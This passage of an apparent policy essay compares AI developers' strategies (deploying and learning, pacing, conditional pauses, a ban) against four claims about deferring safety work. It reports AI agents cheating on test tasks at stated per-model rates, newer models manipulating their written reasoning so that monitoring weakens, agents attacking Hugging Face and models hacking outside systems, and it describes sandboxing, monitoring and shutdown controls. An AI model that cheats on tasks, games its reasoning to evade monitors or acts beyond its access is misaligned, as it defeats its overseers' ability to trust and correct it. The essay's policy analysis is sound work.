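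Moonshot also found that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its competitor DeepSeek, solved 85.7 percent. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they couldn't already get. But a company can make this argument about every release. If each open model stays just behind the strongest one available, open models will keep improving at hacking as fast as the strongest one does.

Maier (2026) pointed out in October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that nobody outside Moonshot could check these figures until the company published the weights. It published them on 4 November, and by then it was too late to act on the results of any check. Anyone with enough hardware can also undo Moonshot's precaution by retraining the model on the missing material, and Moonshot cannot reverse the release. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that open models with growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible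 risk of misuse".

Moonshot argues that open-weight models also help defenders, because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. This is reasonable, but the benefit depends on how quickly they fix what they find.

### Attackers, defenders and outside testers

Releasing a model lets outsiders test it and compare it with others. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

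| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, cheated least. This suggests that developers can reduce at least this kind of fault considerably, though a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. If people gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks a day and it cheated as often as in the tests, it would still cheat 8,000 times a day. Companies also chose to sell models that cheat in more than half of the runs, so finding a fault does not ensure that a company will hold a model back.

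Criminals are using released models too. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So current systems do cause harm, but far less than the catastrophe that the harmlessness claim rules out.

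Organisations have not done much of what they could to prevent these attacks. The number of software flaws that people find and fix is a rough measure of how quickly society adapts. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but because the total has more than doubled, that is now about 1,400 flaws, up from fewer than 700.

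Large companies have kept up better than others. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Progress has been worse on the flaws that Anthropic's models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, the maintainers had fixed about 4 percent.

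That figure may be too pessimistic, because some reports were probably recent and some flaws minor. But if AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix only 200, the backlog grows by 800 a month, and better AI makes it grow faster unless AI also writes and checks the repairs. A repair doesn't protect people until they install it, and in the meantime attackers can use the published fix to work out the flaw. GLM 5.3 built attacks on Firefox this way. So far, AI has helped people find flaws much faster than most of them can repair them, whereas supporters of deferral expect hospitals and banks to strengthen their defences while attackers are still weak.

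### What the cases cannot show

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer or government had made the opposite decision. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, a rival might have released something similar three months or three years later. If the government had left Fable 5 alone, perhaps nothing would have happened, or someone might have found a much worse jailbreak before Anthropic improved its safeguards. Developers can sometimes compare users by giving an update to only some of them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This can show whether the update changes how people use the product that week, but not whether it brings new competitors into the market.

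The record also overrepresents mild failures relative to severe ones. Companies lose little by publishing a frank account of a sycophantic chatbot, but they have strong reasons to keep a worse failure secret. A fault that a model hides doesn't enter the record. Nor would a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to report it.

We can't infer much from the absence of a catastrophe so far. If each of ten major releases had carried a 5 percent chance of causing one, there would still have been about a 60 percent chance that none did. The systems also keep getting stronger, so the next release may be riskier than any before it.

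## What each strategy for developers assumes

Developers have to choose a strategy before the evidence on deferral is complete, because every new model commits them to one. They can keep deploying and learning, slow down together, preserve a lead over rivals to use later for safety work, stop alone, or support a ban that stops everyone. Only continued deployment depends on all four claims. The other strategies avoid some of the claims but add assumptions about rivals and governments.

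### Deploy and learn

OpenAI's position is still the closest to the original proposal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes the company's aim as "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer". But OpenAI now applies many of its safeguards before release. Under the plan it published in November, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release.

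日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the instruction, so a fast switch makes little difference if OpenAI takes two days to notice a problem. The plan therefore depends mostly on monitoring. Lehane writes that OpenAI monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. Pachocki found that newer models are better at manipulating their written reasoning, so this monitoring is weaker protection than it would have been a year or two ago.

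The plan changes what two of the claims require. OpenAI tries to keep an early system harmless by confining it, rather than assuming that it is harmless because it is weak. The company also does not have to rely entirely on a naturally long gap, because it promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The learning claim, however, matters more than before. The tests OpenAI uses to decide whether to continue must work on a model stronger than any they have been used on. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems these tests found.

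Critics can object that OpenAI decides for itself when to stop. In a 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead a second company to lower its standards, and a third could then cite both companies as precedent. OpenAI's record also gives some reason for concern. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

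OpenAI responds by asking for rules that it could not relax on its own. Lehane wants Congress to require common testing, independent assessment and reports of serious incidents, with obligations that grow with a model's capabilities. The rules would cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, and Lehane doesn't want them to become a policy on open-weight models "by another name". This leaves a gap, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. A smaller company could release an open-weight model with a particular ability soon after the law had made a large laboratory add safeguards for that ability.

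Another argument for deploying now is defensive. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief period in which advances in AI can give cyber defenders an advantage before attackers widely have the same abilities. This argument makes the harmlessness claim only for a limited time. It gives developers a reason to get strong models to defenders quickly, but the benefit depends on maintainers fixing the flaws AI finds in their software, and so far they have fixed only a small part of them.

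### Slow down while continuing

Many people who build these systems no longer trust that the gap will be long enough without intervention. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Barak, who expects lessons from current models to carry over to AGI, also signed.

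The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that the laboratories should start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

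In September, Amodei turned the request into a plan. He wrote that two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and no better aligned. "Pacing", as he uses the word, does not mean that companies stop training models. They take long enough to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps:

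1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of agreement are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
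3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to come in this order, but the second is hard to sustain without the first. A company that slows down wants to know that its competitors are slowing down too, and it can't tell from their public releases what they are training.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. The company in the earlier example needs five years for its safety work but has 2.9 if progress continues at 1.9 times the old pace. Two more years would leave it about a month short. If dangerous systems would otherwise arrive after 18 months, two more years would leave it a year and a half short. A delay of this length would therefore help a great deal in a moderately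 fast takeoff and much less in a very fast one.

The plan relies heavily on the learning claim, since extra time helps only if researchers can learn from current models. Amodei calls these models an almost endless gold mine of insight and considers the models of 2023 too weak to have taught much about alignment. That contrast is fair for experiments on deception or cyberattacks. But governments and companies could have spent three years developing ways to verify a slowdown, which the July statement says do not exist. A pause in 2023 might therefore have made pacing in 2026 much easier, even if it had been of little use to alignment researchers.

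Two of Amodei's rivals, Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. These endorsements alone required little of either company. In October, OpenAI listed pacing as one of its three policy aims. It planned to achieve this through joint action by laboratories and government measures that change incentives, but left concrete proposals for later.

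The limit on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed at the end of November would require a measure of AI capability. AI is already far better than nearly everyone at proving theorems but worse than many people at running a long project, so a single score would hide most of what matters. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman has described to employees three proposals that the industry has discussed, and the company will have difficulty getting all frontier developers to agree on one.

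### Speed limits in law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes basing legislation on five principles: mandatory risk assessments; tests and audits of models; evaluators who work inside each company; a speed limit that keeps AI from completely taking over its own development; and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. Governments would use the first three to learn what companies are doing and the last two to restrict it.

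Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones shows how a speed limit could work. Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to produce. The wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which slows progress by about 13 percent. If AI later shortens the work to 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle and halves the pace. A fixed delay therefore slows companies only a little at present and becomes a serious restraint only if development speeds up, which is when people would most need one. If alignment researchers can use the new model during the wait, safety work also gets a head start on capability work.

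Amodei still regards a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not. His belief about safety is close to the learning claim, so the experiments on that claim could in principle change his mind. For example, if each new model needed more repair than the last before it passed the same tests, Anthropic would have less reason to think that careful work at a slower pace was enough.

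Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. The strategy works best for the leading company, but Amodei concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need to know how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

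Some critics of pacing think it is too weak. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is much too short for the slowdown needed. If he is right, the second of Amodei's steps can't achieve much until the third succeeds, and the third is the one Amodei expresses the most doubt about.

### What the White House accord leaves open

The most visible result of the autumn's debate was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

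1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

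This strategy covers training as well as release, which improves on the view that danger begins when customers get access to a model. But none of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance or defines which findings would require it to stop. An auditor could confirm that every control works as designed while the company trains a model that nobody knows how to align.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. A company that breaks its commitments would risk embarrassment and perhaps the White House's anger, but the accord sets no penalty. The Chinese developers of many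 of the strongest open-weight models did not sign.

The accord's supporters and critics disagree about whether more should follow. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Amodei's hope has some basis, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn the measures into law. The companies could use these meetings to agree on a pace, though nothing obliges them to discuss it.

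### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry at all. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to Anthropic's commercial aims, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf also argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any that got in its way.

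Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines, but evaluators whom a company invites have no such power. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries from people who have invested in the company, they aren't independent. If they earn a fifth as much for the same work, many will eventually apply for a job there and won't want to offend a future employer. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on the energy company Enron.

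Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study partly support Karpf's view, though outsiders still learned much more from the study than they had from the company. Invited evaluators can therefore be useful sources of information even if they are poor at enforcement.

By November, Amodei had answered part of the objection, because he wanted a law to require embedded evaluators. Governments could also charge every frontier company a fee and employ the evaluators themselves, so that no company decided their salaries. Karpf could still reply that a company shouldn't design the law that will govern it. That is a reason for legislators to take advice from elsewhere, but a rule can be good even if it favours the company that proposed it. The more immediate difficulty is that the administration prefers self-regulation, and until that changes, competition will probably set the pace if companies don't.

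### Saving a lead or stopping alone

Some people doubt that the companies will ever agree, and ask what a careful company should do by itself. Alexander says it should keep whatever lead it has until the last moment, then use it to do alignment research with AI close to superintelligence.

Timing matters because of *r*, the value of a year of safety work during takeoff relative to a year before it. A company with a six-month lead could stop today and gain six months of work at today's value. If it waited until *r* had reached three, the same six months would be worth 18 months of work now. If *r* had reached ten, as one commenter guessed, they would be worth five years, which is what the company in the example needs.

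A lead may shrink, however. If rivals are six months behind at today's pace and AI then doubles their speed, the company can pause for only three months before they catch up. Theft of the weights could end the lead overnight. To stay ahead until the last moment, the company also has to keep advancing, which pushes its rivals to go faster. So the strategy depends on the pace claim for as long as the company is building its lead, even if it releases little.

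The strategy relies more heavily than ordinary deferral on the claim that the systems it uses are harmless, because the company would be working in its laboratory with a system near superintelligence that it had not yet aligned. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause has the same weakness. Someone also has to recognise the last moment when it comes, which is as hard as identifying the last harmless system.

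A promise to stop later is also hard to believe. Suppose a company earns $2 billion a month from its newest model today and would earn $20 billion a month from one close to superintelligence. A six-month pause that gave up that income would cost $12 billion now and $120 billion later. As time passes, a pause does more for safety, but investors have more reason to oppose it. The promise would be more credible if the founders kept control of the votes or if a law required the pause.

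These doubts are the best reason for a company to stop alone and at once. It would no longer contribute to the race, and its sacrifice might persuade the public that the danger is real. Stopping would probably have little direct effect on timelines. If a company with a two-month lead stops, the frontier reaches any given level at most about two months later, leaving aside effects on investment and other companies' urgency. If the most careful company stops, its rivals would also reach dangerous systems with less attention to safety. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that survival requires coordination.

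That holds for a long stop, but companies have made short ones. When OpenAI paused frontier training in August, Heath reported that it moved resources to safety, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Neither waited for an agreement. A company can apparently withstand a delay of weeks when it has found a specific fault, but nobody has shown this for a delay of years.

A conditional pause would fall between stopping alone and waiting for a treaty. It could work like this:

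1. A company announces that it will stop training above a stated level of capability if certain named rivals do the same.
2. It admits evaluators who can confirm that it has stopped, so that the promise means something to the others.
3. Rivals make matching promises. Nobody has to stop yet, so no company loses ground by being the first to sign.
4. When the last company on the list has signed, all of them stop on the same date.
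5. They resume together once they have met an agreed safety standard, or separately if the evaluators find that one of them has cheated.

The promise in the first step commits a company to very little unless the others join, so it is much easier to give than an unconditional one. It is also the reverse of OpenAI's 2025 clause, which allowed the company to lower its standards if a rival was careless. But a single holdout can prevent the pause from starting. Chinese companies may catch up during the pause if the list leaves them out. If it includes them, evaluators will need access to laboratories in China, which may refuse it. Companies would also have to agree on the safety standard for resuming. In September, OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, and accepted that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

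### Stop until alignment is solved

MIRI would rather have governments stop everyone from building more advanced AI until people know how to align a superintelligence. This strategy does not depend on the gap or pace claims, since no company would be moving towards dangerous systems. It depends on the harmlessness claim only for models that already exist, some of which nobody can withdraw.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would put part of this position into law. Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

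Critics think the precursor traits would catch systems that people already use, as the title of Reason's article suggests. The difficulty extends beyond the wording of one bill. A low limit bans useful and fairly safe products, while a high one may let developers cross into danger before they reach it, because nobody knows which system will be the last harmless one. Supporters of a ban can answer that people would lose some benefits for some years if the limit were too low, but could lose everything if it were too high. That answer is more persuasive the more likely a catastrophe is, and MIRI's estimate of that likelihood is far higher than most developers'.

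In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The camps are closer than usual on this point. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Lehane writes that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version until it is safe. But the words "full" and "fully autonomous" matter, because Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before while people still directed the research. A ban that applied only once people had stopped directing it could come after most of the gap had disappeared.

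The main scientific objection to a halt is that researchers may need stronger systems to learn how to align them. If Amodei is right about 2023, a halt then would have left them experimenting on the equivalent of bacteria. But if current models are, as he thinks, an almost endless source of insight, researchers could study them for years without anyone training a stronger one, and they would lose much less knowledge from a halt in 2026 than from one in 2023. Amodei's remaining reasons against stopping are the benefits of AI and the danger that an authoritarian state would continue alone. A verified worldwide halt would remove that danger, so much of the dispute is about whether such a halt is possible.

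### Ideas are harder to monitor than chips

Carlsmith argued in March 2026 that restraint is justified in principle but hard to carry out, mainly because algorithmic progress is hard to monitor. This problem affects pacing, conditional pauses and a worldwide halt.

Inspectors can find large data centres. Epoch AI could estimate the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite images. Better training methods are harder to detect, because one may be a few pages of text and a small team can develop it on ordinary hardware. Suppose governments ban training a model on more than 100,000 chips. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use, a developer could match the first year's largest permitted model with about 33,000 chips after one year and about 400 after five. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller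 clusters, or governments would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year.

A halt would probably also slow algorithmic research, because companies would have less reason to fund it and researchers couldn't test their ideas at full scale. If efficiency then improved only 1.5-fold a year, a developer would still need about 13,000 chips after five years, and that many chips would be much easier to detect. Restraint could therefore last for some years without perfect control over ideas. To last for decades, it would probably need limits on research and publication, which are more intrusive than limits on chips.

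Embedded evaluators are a partial answer, because they can see a company's algorithmic research as well as its hardware, but only if the company admits them. Amodei's first step is therefore better suited to pacing known laboratories than to detecting secret programmes, and fear of secret programmes is one of the main reasons governments give up on restraint.

### The strategies and the four claims

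| Strategy | Harmlessness | Gap | Learning | Pace | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy and learn | Needed, with confinement making up for greater ability | Needed, unless the company slows down in time | Needed | Needed | The company acts on its own warnings |
| Slow down together | Needed while development continues | Partly created by agreement | Needed | Needed only as far as the limits fail | Rivals and governments agree and can check one another |
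| Save a lead and spend it late | Needed for systems near superintelligence, inside the laboratory | Replaced by the lead | Needed over a short final step | Needed while the company builds its lead | The company recognises the last moment and stops |
| Stop alone | Needed for rivals' systems | Needed, because rivals continue | Needed if rivals are to use what the company learns | Not needed for its own systems | Others follow, or use its safety work |
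| Stop everyone until alignment is solved | Needed for existing models only | Not needed | Needed only if the solution comes from experiments on existing models | Not needed | Governments can enforce the halt, and researchers can solve alignment during it |
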